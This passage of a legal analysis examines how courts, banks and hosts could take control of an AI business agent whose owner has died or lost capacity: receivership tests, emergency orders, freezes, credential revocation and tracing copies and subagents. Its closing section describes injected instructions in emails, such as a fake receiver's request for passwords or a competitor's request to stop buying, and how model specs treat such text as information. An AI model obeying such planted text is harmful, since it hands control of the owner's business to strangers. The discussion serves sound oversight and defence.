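- the legal ground for the particular appointment, such as incapacity or insolvency.

Petitions for a receiver often fail on the final item. In Delaware, the test under section 291 is known as "insolvency plus". According to the National Law Review, the petitioner must first prove insolvency by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases. The petitioner must then show that creditors or stockholders need a neutral third party to protect them, and that the appointment's likely benefits outweigh any harm it could do.

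A founder's attempt to put her own company into receivership shows how hard the first part can be. Melissa Brandao asked the Delaware Court of Chancery for a receiver over HerdDogg, an agricultural technology company. The court's *Weekly Court of Chancery Calendar of Courtroom Proceedings* (2026) lists a phone hearing before a magistrate in July. Law360's *Agtech Co. Beats Its Founder's Receiver Bid In Del. Court* reports that the court then recommended dismissing the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again. Her allegations of insolvency lacked support, and her claims largely repeated a federal lawsuit that a Colorado court had dismissed. That was probably the case described in WDAY Radio's *Judge dismisses lawsuit involving North Dakota Wonder Fund, O’Leary*, in which Brandao accused the investor Kevin O'Leary of defrauding investors. The Chancery ruling was a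 recommendation, and a party who objects to a magistrate's report can ask a judge to consider the matter again from the start.

A petitioner needs more than a suspicion that a company is in trouble. In an earlier case about a company developing cancer treatments, a minority stockholder argued that a neutral person had to rescue its intellectual property. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against the stockholder after a trial because the petition included no evidence of what the company's assets were worth. Morris James' *Chancery Upholds Claim for the Appointment of a Receiver* describes a 2022 petition that survived a motion to dismiss. The company had negative income, and the petitioners alleged that it had mixed personal debts with its own and had repaid favoured creditors first. The petitioners still had to prove those facts.

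When an agent is orphaned, the second part of the test, usually the harder one, should be easy to satisfy, since a company with nobody in charge has an obvious need for a neutral person. The first part may be harder than in an ordinary case, because a competent agent keeps collecting money and paying bills, and a supplier who is paid on time would have little evidence to show a judge. Since Dana's business is solvent, a petition under section 291 ought to fail. Her relatives would do better to rely on her death or incapacity, because neither requires proof that the business is insolvent. For a conservatorship, they would normally need clear and convincing evidence that Dana could not manage her affairs.

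### Whom to notify

Unless a judge grants an urgent order without notice, the people affected have a right to know about the petition. In a conservatorship, the petitioner must have the papers delivered to Dana personally, even if she may not understand them, and close relatives also receive notice. An application to open an estate goes to heirs and anyone named in the will. In a Delaware receivership, the Register in Chancery, a court official, notifies stockholders and creditors unless the court orders otherwise.

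Companies without people are difficult to serve with legal papers. In the Forum Mobile case, the petitioner sent its papers to the defunct company's last known registered agent, a firm that accepts legal documents on a company's behalf. Laster recounts that the firm rejected them with a form letter that listed four possible reasons without indicating which one applied.

Papers emailed to Dana's business would reach the AI agent first. It might file them away, reply as though they were a customer complaint, or offer a settlement. It is uncertain whether notice to the agent counts as notice to Dana, so a careful petitioner would also use post and personal delivery. The petitioner should tell the host, the developer and the bank too, because the administrator will need all of them to cooperate, though existing law does not generally require this notice.

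### Choosing a suitable administrator

The petitioner can usually suggest an administrator, but the judge does not have to accept the suggestion. One petitioner in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re VBR Agency, LLC* asked to become the receiver himself. He was a former manager of the entity that had managed the company, and both the entity and the company were defunct. The court noted that his papers contained almost no other information about him.

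Conflict rules are strictest for receivers and bankruptcy trustees. A uniform act on commercial real estate receiverships, adopted by a number of states, generally disqualifies a party's creditors and debtors and anyone with a material financial interest in the outcome. Although the act was written for real estate, its list is a sensible starting point for AI agents. The rules for estates and conservatorships are looser, since the law often gives priority to a relative who stands to inherit.

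The developer should help the administrator because it understands the model, but it should not serve as one. It earns money when the agent runs, and it might have to defend a lawsuit over what the agent did. If Dana's agent had ordered ten times too much stock, the developer, as administrator, would be deciding whether to investigate its own product.

Dana's largest supplier would have a different conflict of interest. It might use the agent to pay its own invoice before anyone else's, or have the agent keep ordering from it. The Uniform Probate Code allows a creditor to serve as personal representative if nobody with priority comes forward, but a judge should be reluctant to give that creditor control of an agent that can spend money on its own. A lender's nominee is less of a problem if the nominee is independent and answers to the court.

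Dana's brother would be a reasonable choice in variants A and B. He may know how she ran the business, and the law gives relatives priority partly because they tend to care about the person. But he might keep the agent running too long in the hope of inheriting a going concern. A judge could appoint him on condition that he hires technical help and stops new purchases until somebody has reviewed them. In variant C, where creditors' interests come first, an independent professional would be better.

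Judges often require an administrator to post a bond, an insurer's guarantee to pay the estate if the administrator steals or mismanages its property. Courts commonly base the amount on the property's value and expected income. That may be too low for an agent that can make commitments that exceed the bank balance. A judge could set a higher bond or, more cheaply, move most of Dana's $60,000 into an account the agent cannot reach.

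Licensing rules vary more. In England and Wales, anyone who acts as a company's administrator or liquidator must be a licensed insolvency practitioner, except the official receiver, who is a civil servant. The US has no general licence for receivers, although some states license or certify professional guardians. No licence for either role is known to test whether its holder can manage an AI agent.

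### Abuse by petitioners and administrators

An absent owner cannot object to a bad appointment, and some people have built businesses around companies whose owners are absent. In May 2012, the SEC suspended trading in the shares of 379 dormant companies in one day, before fraudsters could hijack them (SEC 2012). Hijackers commonly become a company's custodian by filing false statements in a state court, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Beware of Custodianship Shells and Reverse Mergers*.

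The Forum Mobile opinion shows how a custodian can profit from control, although the court made no finding of fraud. Synergy, the petitioner, had obtained custodianships over three Delaware companies and, together with another firm, over thirteen companies from other states. In the Delaware cases, its president took control as custodian and authorised a single new share that carried 60% of the votes. That share then went to an outside buyer, either directly or through Synergy or its president. When it went through one of them, the buyer paid $25,000. Synergy's petition also did not mention an earlier decision refusing the same kind of request, an omission that Laster called "particularly egregious."

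Laster had appointed an independent lawyer to examine the petition and consult the SEC. The lawyer recommended granting it with safeguards, including disclosure of conflicts, an independent director and a duty to report any investigation to the court. Laster refused the petition on other grounds, but the safeguards would suit orphaned agents. An agent with a funded account, working passwords and a good reputation among customers could be worth more than a dormant listing, and a stranger might pose as a worried supplier to take control of it.

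Appointing someone other than the petitioner does not remove the risk. A Delaware court removed Thomas Braziel, whom it had appointed receiver of the defunct company Fund.com, after his "defalcations" came to light (Laster, *B.E. Capital Management Fund LP v. Fund.com Inc*, 2026). Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Reviews Report of Special Magistrate Regarding Receivership* (2024) describes the court's review of a report on the misconduct. The successor receiver then faced an objection over whether Braziel could bid for the company's assets. Restructuring GlobalView's *B.E. Capital Management Fund LP v. Fund.com Inc* (2026) stresses how much judges defer to receivers on ordinary business decisions, which makes the original choice of receiver more important.

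Guardians have exploited their position too. April Parks ran a guardianship business in Nevada, and courts appointed her guardian of many elderly people. She pleaded guilty to exploitation, theft and perjury, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. Her wards could do little to check what she did in their names. An agent's administrator would have a similar advantage, since they could control both the money and the agent's records. The court could reduce that advantage by ordering the host to keep a separate copy of the logs.

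### Whether courts have the expertise

Many judges and receivers probably do not understand AI systems well enough to supervise one, but courts routinely deal with businesses whose technology they could not run themselves. Federal judges can appoint their own expert witnesses and special masters to handle complicated parts of a case. A 2002 judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a three-person technical committee to help enforce its terms. Under section 291, a Delaware receiver can "appoint an agent or agents", meaning human assistants, who could include a software engineer.

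This answers the objection better for a large company than for Dana, because an expert's fees could quickly use up the $14,200 her business has to spare. The first questions are fairly simple. The engineer has to find out which accounts the agent can use and how to cut off its access, and can do both without understanding how the model reaches its decisions. It is much harder to judge whether the agent is safe to leave running, and an administrator who cannot afford that advice has a good reason to switch it off.

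## How quickly an administrator can be appointed

At 150 outward actions a day, Dana's agent takes one about every ten minutes. The table shows how many it would take if nobody stepped in for a given time after her death or stroke.

| Time with nobody in charge | Outward actions | What takes that long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 300 | Finding a lawyer at once and getting an urgent order |
| 5 days (120 hours) | 750 | The minimum wait after a death for an ordinary personal representative in many states |
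| 19 days | 2,850 | The gap between a judge's ruling and the written order in a Utah receivership |
| 21 days | 3,150 | Using up the prepaid computing |

The count is only a rough guide to harm. Most of these actions are messages or small price changes, and a single large order could do more damage than a week of them. The count also holds only if somebody goes to court straight away. Dana's family would hear about her stroke the same day, but they might not learn for weeks that software was buying stock in her name, and no emergency procedure can shorten that delay.

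### Restraining orders and receivers

The quickest order from a US civil court is usually a temporary restraining order. Rule 65 of the federal civil rules, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, lets a judge grant one ex parte (before hearing the other side). The applicant must swear to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can respond. The applicant's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require notice.

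Dana's death would largely explain the lack of notice. Irreparable harm is harder to show, because courts do not normally treat a loss of money as irreparable. A petitioner would do better to describe payments the estate could not realistically recover, such as cryptocurrency transfers to strangers.

The rule sets no minimum wait, so a judge can sign the order on the day of the application. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause. The other side can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice, but this does little to protect an owner who is dead or unconscious. The applicant must also put up security to cover the losses of anyone the court wrongly restrained.

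An order against Dana's company might not stop the agent. An order under Rule 65 binds the parties, their officers, agents and employees, and others acting in concert with them, provided they have actual notice. "Agents" here means people, whom a judge can punish for disobedience. A company with nobody left has no one to carry out the order. It is also unclear whether a host that only rents out a server is acting in concert with its customer. The petitioner should therefore name the host and the bank in the application and ask for an order addressed to each.

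A restraining order also doesn't put anyone in charge, so the petitioner needs a receiver. Rule 66 contains neither a test nor a time limit for appointing one. It requires federal courts to follow their historical practice or a local rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (1989) described a federal receiver as an extraordinary remedy and held that a state statute allowing one on a mortgage default was not enough. But judges sometimes appoint receivers ex parte, particularly in fraud cases. In February 2009, for example, a federal judge in Texas put a receiver in charge of the financier Allen Stanford's companies at the start of the SEC's case against him.

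A dispute over Dana's business would probably go to a state court anyway. Federal courts generally hear private disputes under state law only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

Even after a judge has ruled, the paperwork can take weeks. A receivership order attached to U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Lex Vest LTD v. Emanations Communications Group LC* (2023) came from a Utah state judge, who granted the motion for a receiver at a hearing at 9 a.m. on 5 April 2023. The receiver's appointment took effect at that moment. A second hearing on 7 April dealt with his powers, and the judge signed the written order on 24 April. (The federal court's own order, on 20 June, only let the receiver take the company's place in a separate lawsuit.)

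Because the order was backdated, one of its deadlines had passed before it was signed. It gave the companies 14 days from 7 April to list their property and hand over login details, but the judge did not sign it until 24 April. The order also had two starting dates, 5 April for the appointment and 7 April for its scope. Dana's agent would have taken 300 actions between those dates, and a supplier might reasonably have asked who had authority over them. Until the order was signed, a bank that had attended neither hearing would have had only the receiver's word for his powers. A petitioner concerned about an AI agent could ask the judge to sign a one-page order at the first hearing, naming the accounts that the receiver controls immediately, and leave the other terms for later.

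### Emergency conservators

The uniform guardianship act of 2017 provides a faster procedure for people who lose capacity. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reproduces the act with its official comments and the changes proposed for Kansas. Under section 413, a court may appoint an emergency conservator if three conditions hold:

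- the appointment is likely to prevent substantial and irreparable harm to the person's property or financial interests;
- nobody else appears to have the authority and willingness to act;
- there is reason to believe that grounds for an ordinary conservatorship exist.

If Dana's brother holds a power of attorney that covers the business and is willing to use it, the second condition fails.

The court normally has to give reasonable notice of a hearing. It can appoint an administrator without notice only if an affidavit or testimony shows that the harm would happen before a hearing with notice could be held. The court must then notify Dana and her lawyer within 48 hours of the appointment and hold a hearing within five days on whether the appointment was appropriate. According to the official comment, appointments without notice should be very rare. But an agent that can empty a bank account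 within a day fits this exception well, particularly if its log records large purchases already under way.

An emergency conservator can serve for up to 60 days, and the court can extend this once by up to 60 more. The conservator has only the powers that the order lists, so the petition should name the agent, its hosting account and its payment accounts. A conservator with authority over only "bank accounts" could cut off the money but might have trouble persuading the host to suspend the agent.

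States have adjusted the timetable, though Mississippi's version, published by FindLaw, keeps the 48-hour, five-day and 60-day limits. The Maine Legislature's *§5-413. Emergency conservator* allows an extension of up to 120 days and requires a hearing only if somebody objects, and then within 14 days. This is risky for an owner who cannot object and has no relatives paying attention. Maine expects petitioners to tell close relatives before filing, but excuses notice that would not be effective. The Kansas proposal would shorten the first term to 30 days, allow up to three 30-day extensions, and require the harm to be imminent.

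Georgia's statute (Counsel Stack copy) calls for an emergency hearing three to five days after the petition and allows an interim appointment without notice. New Mexico's statute (also from Counsel Stack) sets a hearing within ten business days of the motion and requires the petitioner to serve the person within 24 hours of an appointment made without notice. Florida's probate rules, in *Chapter III · Guardianship*, require only 24 hours' notice before a hearing on an emergency temporary guardian, or less if waiting that long would cause substantial harm.

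The petitioner should ask for the right kind of emergency appointment. Under the Maine Legislature's *§5-312. Emergency guardian*, the court looks for substantial harm to the person, whereas Dana's agent threatens her property. An emergency guardian might be appropriate for an agent that orders its owner's medication, for example.

Section 404 of the uniform act also lets a judge order that a person's property be preserved and applied while a conservatorship petition is pending, before anyone is appointed. The judge can do this after a preliminary hearing, without notice to others. Massachusetts's *Section 5-412A* contains a similar power. Both provisions tie the order to supporting the person or their dependants, so it would be easiest to obtain if Dana lived on the income from the business. It is less clear that a judge could use this power to protect customers or suppliers.

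### Special administrators after a death

If Dana dies without anyone ready to act, her family may assume that they have to wait for probate. The Uniform Probate Code does impose a short delay. In Minnesota, the registrar, a court official who handles uncontested applications, cannot appoint an ordinary personal representative until 120 hours after the death (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *524.3-307 Informal Appointment Proceedings; Delay in Order; Duty of Registrar*). For someone who lived in another state, the wait is usually 30 days, longer than the agent's prepaid computing would last.

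Neither delay applies to a special administrator, who represents the estate temporarily. The Arizona Legislature's *14-3614. Special administrator; appointment* allows any interested person to ask the registrar to appoint one informally when the estate needs protection before an ordinary representative is in place. A judge can also appoint one after notice and a hearing, or without notice in an emergency. In principle, Dana's brother could apply the morning after her death and have authority over the agent that afternoon.

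These sections don't require the court to act that quickly. If an application waits in a registrar's queue for a week, the agent takes 1,050 more actions, so the brother should telephone the court and explain the urgency. Like any personal representative, he would not automatically control an agent that belonged to a company.

Under the Uniform Probate Code, a personal representative can ratify acts that others did for the estate before the appointment, if those acts would have been proper for the representative. A relative who asks the host to pause the agent on the first day might therefore obtain approval afterwards. Ratification would not protect a relative who sold stock or paid a favoured creditor in the meantime.

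### Bankruptcy and the automatic stay

In variant C, if someone with authority files for bankruptcy on the company's behalf, the filing itself counts as the order for relief, which puts the company into bankruptcy, according to GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the United States trustee, a Justice Department official, must then "promptly" appoint an interim trustee from a standing panel, according to Counsel Stack's *Interim trustee*. No judge has to find an emergency first. This may be the most dependable fast route for a failed company, but a company without managers has nobody to sign the petition. A receiver could sign it if the court allowed. The receiver in the Utah case could file for bankruptcy only after notice, a hearing and a further court order.

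When creditors file instead, the company can keep operating as though no case existed until the court grants relief, unless the court orders otherwise. An agent could therefore keep trading lawfully for weeks after its principal's creditors had gone to court. The creditors could ask the judge to bar new purchases in the meantime.

Creditors could also ask for an interim trustee before the order for relief. The statute permits this in a Chapter 7 case if necessary to preserve property or prevent loss, but only after notice to the debtor and a hearing. Under *Rule 2001* of the bankruptcy rules, the creditors must provide a bond to compensate the debtor if the case turns out to be unjustified. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont treats this bond as a check on the creditors' power. Chen, writing for the law firm Weil, reports that one court called an interim trustee "an even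 more extreme remedy" than the involuntary petition.

The hearing can take more than a week to arrange. Watson's *Order on Motion for Appointment of Interim Trustee and on Related Matters* describes a 1980 Alabama case in which the court, on 7 October, set a continued hearing for 16 October. Dana's agent could take 1,350 actions in those nine days. If the creditors do not seek an interim trustee and nobody contests the petition, the court must grant relief, but the debtor normally has 21 days after receiving the summons to respond. By then the agent would have used up its prepaid computing.

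Filing any of these petitions immediately triggers the automatic stay, which GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* applies to "all entities". The stay stops lawsuits, debt collection and attempts to seize or control the debtor's property. According to a Senate report reproduced by CustomsMobile, it gives the debtor "a breathing spell from his creditors." It would not halt the agent, because it restrains acts against the debtor or the debtor's property, not the debtor's own business. Dana's creditors would have to stop demanding payment, but her agent could go on placing orders.

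The stay can even make it riskier to stop the agent. A host that suspended the account to force payment of an old bill would probably violate the stay, and a suspension for other reasons might count as an attempt to control the debtor's property. In *Citizens Bank of Maryland v. Strumpf* (1995), however, the Supreme Court allowed a bank to place a temporary hold on part of a bankrupt customer's account while it asked permission to set the money off against a loan. That decision helps banks that are owed money, but it does not give banks a general power to freeze an agent's spending. The stay also has an exception for governments enforcing regulations, so a regulator could still act against an agent that was breaking the law.

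English insolvency law lets some lenders appoint an administrator more quickly, without a hearing. The lender must hold a suitable floating charge, which is a form of security over a company's changing assets. The appointment takes effect when the lender files the required notice at court, which it can do outside office hours. The lender has this power because the company agreed to it when it borrowed the money.

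### Why bank receivers can take over within hours

US bank regulators can act even faster. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. California's banking regulator closed it the next morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver, without first asking a court. Insured customers had access to their deposits by the following Monday.

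This speed is possible because the authorities have powers and information before a bank fails. Banks need a licence to operate, regulators inspect their books, and a statute sets out when the authorities can close a bank and who takes over. When a bank weakens gradually, the FDIC can also look for a buyer in advance and transfer the business over a weekend. Silicon Valley Bank failed too suddenly for that. The receiver had control within hours but did not announce a buyer for most of the bank until 26 March.

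The owners can challenge a closure afterwards. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court accepted that the authorities could seize a savings and loan association before a hearing, partly because delay could harm its credit.

A legislature could give a public office similar powers over the agents that hold the most money. The office would need a register of agents, a contact at each host, and a clear test for whether an agent had lost its principal. The cost would be hard to justify for small businesses such as bicycle shops. The constitutional argument is also weaker for an unlicensed business than for a bank, because Dana never accepted that kind of supervision as a condition of trading.

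### Freezing first and appointing later

One objection is that no court can act as fast as an agent. Dana's agent is slow for software. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight's managers were present throughout and could not stop it in time, so a judge could not have done so either.

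Agents like that need protections set up before anything goes wrong, such as spending limits or credentials that expire by themselves. For Dana's agent, it is better to freeze purchases first and appoint an administrator later. A judge needs much less evidence to stop new purchases than to choose an administrator and define their powers, and can lift the freeze the next day if Dana turns up. The court does not have to respond to each action separately, because the agent cannot buy anything once its payments stop working. The companies that control those payments can sometimes act without waiting for a judge.

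A host's authority comes mainly from its contract. Cloud companies commonly reserve the right to suspend an account that presents a security risk, breaks their rules or could expose them to liability. These clauses might cover an agent making orders for a dead customer, but might not cover one doing its job for a customer who is ill. Since Dana has paid for 21 days, a host that suspended her agent on a stranger's word could breach its contract. The developer's own terms give it similar powers over access to its model.

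The rules for banks are clearer when a customer dies. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which all US states have adopted in some form, a bank may keep paying the customer's cheques until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Even then, it may pay cheques written before the death for ten days, unless someone claiming an interest in the account tells it to stop. A similar rule keeps business payment orders valid until the bank knows of the death, although how it applies to an order that an AI agent sends after the death is less clear. Dana's brother should therefore tell the bank at once and, as a likely heir, ask it to stop payments.

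Incapacity is more awkward, because the bank's authority ends only when it knows that a court has found the customer incompetent. A telephone call about Dana's stroke does not end that authority, so any pause depends on the account terms. If a company holds the account, the company is the customer, so Dana's death or illness does not end the bank's authority. A bank that wrongly refuses a valid payment may owe damages.

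Online marketplaces and payment processors often have contractual rights to hold funds or block sales. Suppliers can also refuse new orders from Dana's agent, and her brother could probably reach the largest ones by telephone within an hour.

A pause can also do harm. If the bank freezes the whole account, nobody can pay the $800 to ship the 40 prepaid orders, and customers may start reversing their card payments. If the host stops the agent completely, the agent can no longer cancel surplus orders or answer complaints. An abrupt stop could leave a transaction half finished, with the money sent but no order recorded. The danger would be greater for an agent that schedules medicine deliveries or keeps a refrigerated warehouse running.

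A partial pause would often be better. The bank could block transfers above a small amount, or the host could disable the agent's purchasing tools and leave its customer messages working. But the host may not understand a customer's system well enough to disable one without the other, and the bank may not know what a payment is for. If a partial pause isn't practical, stopping the agent for a day or two is probably less risky for Dana's business, since late bicycle parts are easier to fix than $60,000 of unwanted stock.

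Legislators could protect a host or bank that pauses an agent in good faith on credible evidence that its principal has gone. One model is Rule 2165 of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. It lets a broker hold a suspicious transaction for 15 business days, and under certain conditions for up to 40 more, if the broker reasonably believes that somebody is financially exploiting an older or impaired customer. The rule would not cover Dana's agent, which is following her instructions rather than exploiting her. A law for agents should set a much shorter limit, perhaps five days, require the company to preserve the agent's records, and end the pause unless somebody has gone to court by then.

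## Taking control of the agent

An appointment changes who has legal authority over Dana's agent, but the agent keeps working from the same instructions, with the same credentials, until somebody changes them. In the first few days, the administrator has to get the host, the developer and the bank to accept the court order. The administrator also has to save the records, replace the credentials and set up the agent to take instructions from someone other than Dana. Existing law provides most of the powers needed to do this, though nobody is known to have used them on an AI agent.

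### What the order should name

An August 2025 receivership order in *Kinnetz v. Benaiah Holdings* is a useful model. A federal judge in South Dakota found evidence of potential fraud and put a receiver in charge of two companies, Benaiah Capital and Benaiah Digital. The *Order Granting Timothy A. Kinnetz Revocable Trust's Motion to Appoint a Receiver* defines the property as all of the companies' tangible and intangible assets, including software, licences, contract rights, deposit accounts and anything they acquire later. The receiver alone has the powers of a chief executive. Third parties must give the receiver electronic access to the companies' accounts, software, websites, hosting sites and cloud storage, and service providers must follow the receiver's instructions on accounts connected with the property.

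With that wording, a receiver could probably take over an ordinary business agent. But the judge was dealing with companies that still had people in them, and some parts of an orphaned agent would be easy to miss, such as its subagents, the other agents it starts to handle part of a task.

| What to name | For Dana's agent | Gap in the 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Host, email, marketplace, bank and payment accounts, with account numbers | Covers the companies' accounts, but not one in a founder's own name |
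| Model access | The account with the developer | Falls under general words such as "service providers" |
| Keys | API keys, access tokens, wallet keys, and the phone and email address that reset passwords | People must hand over passwords, but nobody has to cancel the old ones |
| Memory | Instruction files, saved notes and scheduled tasks | Counts as software or data, but a running agent could overwrite it |
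| Logs | Records that Dana, the host and the developer hold | The duty to preserve records falls on the parties, not on the host |
| Copies and subagents | Every running copy, backup and subagent, whoever hosts it | No express mention |

The gap on logs is the most urgent because hosts commonly delete old logs on a schedule. The gap on copies is harder to fill. The companies and their representatives must tell the receiver where any relocated property has gone, but if Dana worked alone, perhaps nobody else knows. The Utah receivership order reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada would help more with a copy on a contractor's server, because it covers assets "wherever located and by whomever held" and names data, computers and devices.

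A judge could deal with most of these gaps in one paragraph of the order. It could define the property to include the AI agent that operates the business, every copy and subagent, its instructions, memory and logs, the credentials it uses, and the principal's rights under contracts with hosts and developers. Dana owns those contract rights but not the underlying model, so the order can put the administrator in charge of her account without claiming to transfer the model. The judge should also order the host to preserve its logs and the developer to cancel old keys when the administrator asks.

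### Serving the host, the developer and the bank

The administrator should contact the bank first, since blocking payments limits the damage while the other recipients read the order. The host, which controls the server, comes next, followed by the developer, the email provider and any marketplace where the business sells. Each needs a certified copy of the order and a short list of what to do. The host, for instance, might have to save a complete copy of the server, block outgoing purchases and move the account into the administrator's name. Without such a list, a host that receives 40 pages of legal definitions may do nothing until its lawyers have read them.

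An order for an AI agent should also set deadlines in hours, at least for stopping payments and preserving records. The South Dakota order gives third parties three business days after receiving a copy, including by email, to turn over assets. The judge signed it on a Friday, so a company that received it that day had until the following Wednesday. An AI agent could keep trading during a delay like that. The order's clause on electronic access has no deadline.

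A company that ignores the South Dakota order risks a contempt hearing. That threat is weaker against a foreign host. The order asks foreign courts for help, but the host may be entitled to wait until a court in its own country recognises the receiver. If Dana's server were abroad, the administrator might get quicker results from a US model developer, because most agents stop working when they lose access to their model.

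### Accounts of someone who has died or lost capacity

A personal representative often starts with much less than the South Dakota receiver had. The probate court issues a document confirming the appointment, which usually contains nothing about software. Most US states have filled part of this gap by adopting the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015. The act covers personal representatives, conservators, trustees and people acting under a power of attorney, but not receivers or bankruptcy trustees, who must rely on their court orders or on bankruptcy law.

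The act ranks the owner's directions by how they were given. If the provider offers an online tool for naming someone who may see the account, a choice made there normally comes first. A will, trust or power of attorney comes next. If Dana left no directions in either form, the provider's terms of service apply, and they may restrict or rule out access.

After a death, the representative can normally obtain a catalogue of the person's electronic communications (addresses, dates and times), along with other digital records. The contents of the communications are available only if the person consented or a court orders their disclosure. In Dana's case, the catalogue would show that the agent wrote to a supplier on Tuesday, but not that it promised to buy 200 wheels. The representative should therefore ask the probate judge for an order covering contents, and explain that the estate cannot identify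 its commitments without them.

A conservator needs a court order to access digital assets, and the judge may grant one after an opportunity for a hearing. A conservator with general authority over Dana's property can also ask a provider to suspend her account for good cause. In variant B, the petition should expressly request digital access, or the conservator may have to return to court for it.

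Even where the act applies, it deals mainly with disclosure. A provider can choose to give full access, partial access or a copy of the records. A host could therefore comply by sending a copy while the agent went on placing orders. Providers also have 60 days to respond to a proper request before the representative can ask a court to compel them. By then Dana's agent would have run out of prepaid computing, and the host might have deleted the server. The act is also little help when a company owns the account.

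Under Apple's iCloud terms, accounts are non-transferable unless the law requires otherwise, and Apple may delete an account and its contents after receiving a death certificate. A relative who reports a death to a provider with similar terms, hoping for access, might trigger the deletion of records the estate needs. The first letter should demand that the provider preserve the records, and it should go out before the death certificate or with it.

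The act treats a representative acting within their authority as an authorised user under computer-fraud laws, but it forbids them to impersonate the account holder. An administrator should therefore not log in as Dana and send the agent messages in her name, even if they have her password. A relative who does this before anyone has been appointed has even less legal protection.

### Saving the records and replacing the credentials

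Once payments have stopped, the administrator should save the agent's state before changing it. Many agents rewrite their own notes as they work, and a restart can erase anything in temporary memory. Ideally the host copies the whole server at a single moment. The copy should include the instructions, saved notes, scheduled tasks, message history and a list of active credentials.

The administrator should also record which model the agent was using, because developers replace models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. An expert who tests Dana's agent three months later might test a different model from the one that bought the stock.

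The next step is to take over the email address and phone number that can reset other passwords, because anyone else who controls them could undo the rest of the work. The administrator can then secure the host's management account, the payment accounts and the agent's other keys.

Changing the password may not be enough, because many systems renew access tokens automatically to keep long tasks running. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the digital identity standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends that operators be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly and log every sign-in. Dana's administrator should cancel both the current tokens and the credentials used to renew them, then check that none of them still work.

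*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. A supplier's system that checks only authentication may keep accepting orders placed with Dana's key after her death, regardless of any change in legal authority.

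The administrator, the agent and Dana should each have a separate login. South warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users', which makes it hard to establish who did what. With separate credentials, the log would show which instructions came from Dana before the stroke and which came from the administrator afterwards.

Spending limits can be fairly simple for a business of this size. Shipping the 40 prepaid orders would cost $800, and another month of computing would cost $900. The administrator could leave $1,700 in an account the agent can use and move the other $58,300 out of its reach. Since the average order costs $20 to ship, a limit of $50 per payment should allow most shipping payments while blocking almost all stock purchases. The administrator would pay the host directly.

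Some products already limit agents more strictly by requiring the owner to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, described in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), shows the owner the merchant, the items and the total, and the owner approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. An agent that could pay only this way would stop buying when its owner died. The administrator could not pass the owner's fingerprint or face scan, and would need to set up a new payment method.

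### Finding copies and subagents

Dana might have left a test version of the agent on her laptop, a backup on another server and a subagent that checks prices every night. Surapani and colleagues note that subagents can have separate memories and independent credentials, so stopping the main agent may not stop them.

The administrator can start with bank and card statements, which may show payments to a second host. The developer can list every key on Dana's account and when each was last used. The administrator should also look through scheduled tasks, code repositories and old computers.

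Cancelling keys can reveal copies of the agent that nobody wrote down. If such a copy keeps trying a cancelled key, the developer's system may record the time and network address of the failed attempts, and a court can order the company that provides that address to identify its customer. This does not work for a copy that uses another person's key or runs a freely downloadable model on its own computer.

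Comparing records can sometimes reveal that something else is using the agent's accounts. Suppose the main agent's log shows 110 outward actions in a day, while the email, marketplace and supplier accounts together show 150. Something else took the other 40, perhaps a subagent, a second copy or an intruder. Other warning signs include two different replies to one customer and charges for model use after the administrator has stopped the agent.

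### Whose instructions the agent follows

A judge can order people and companies to cooperate with the administrator. An AI model responds to the text it receives, and developers train models to give some sources more weight than others.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are customers who build something with the model and usually write its standing instructions, while users talk to what operators have built. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not their identity. Dana built her agent and uses it, so she is both. A court-appointed administrator has to take over one or both of her roles, because administrators are not a separate kind of principal.

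Instructions in emails, documents and search results do not come from a principal, even if a principal shares the material with Claude. Claude should treat them "as information rather than as commands". So an email saying that a court has appointed a receiver, and asking for the passwords, should not give its sender control, even if what it says is true. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user.

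Askell and colleagues write that Claude can be less wary of an unverified instruction to behave more conservatively, because it would often follow the same request from an ordinary user. Dana's brother might therefore have more success asking the agent to hold off buying than asking for control of it. Either request could fail, and a competitor could also ask the agent to hold off buying in order to disrupt the business.

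OpenAI's rules are similar, but it uses "developer" for the customer Anthropic calls an operator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks fixed rules highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the operator's instructions, the user's requests and default guidelines. Quoted text and the output of tools, such as a program that reads email, have no authority by default. The application labels each message with its role, and the model cannot change the label. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same general scheme, in which the model should prioritize both the letter and the spirit of higher-ranking instructions.

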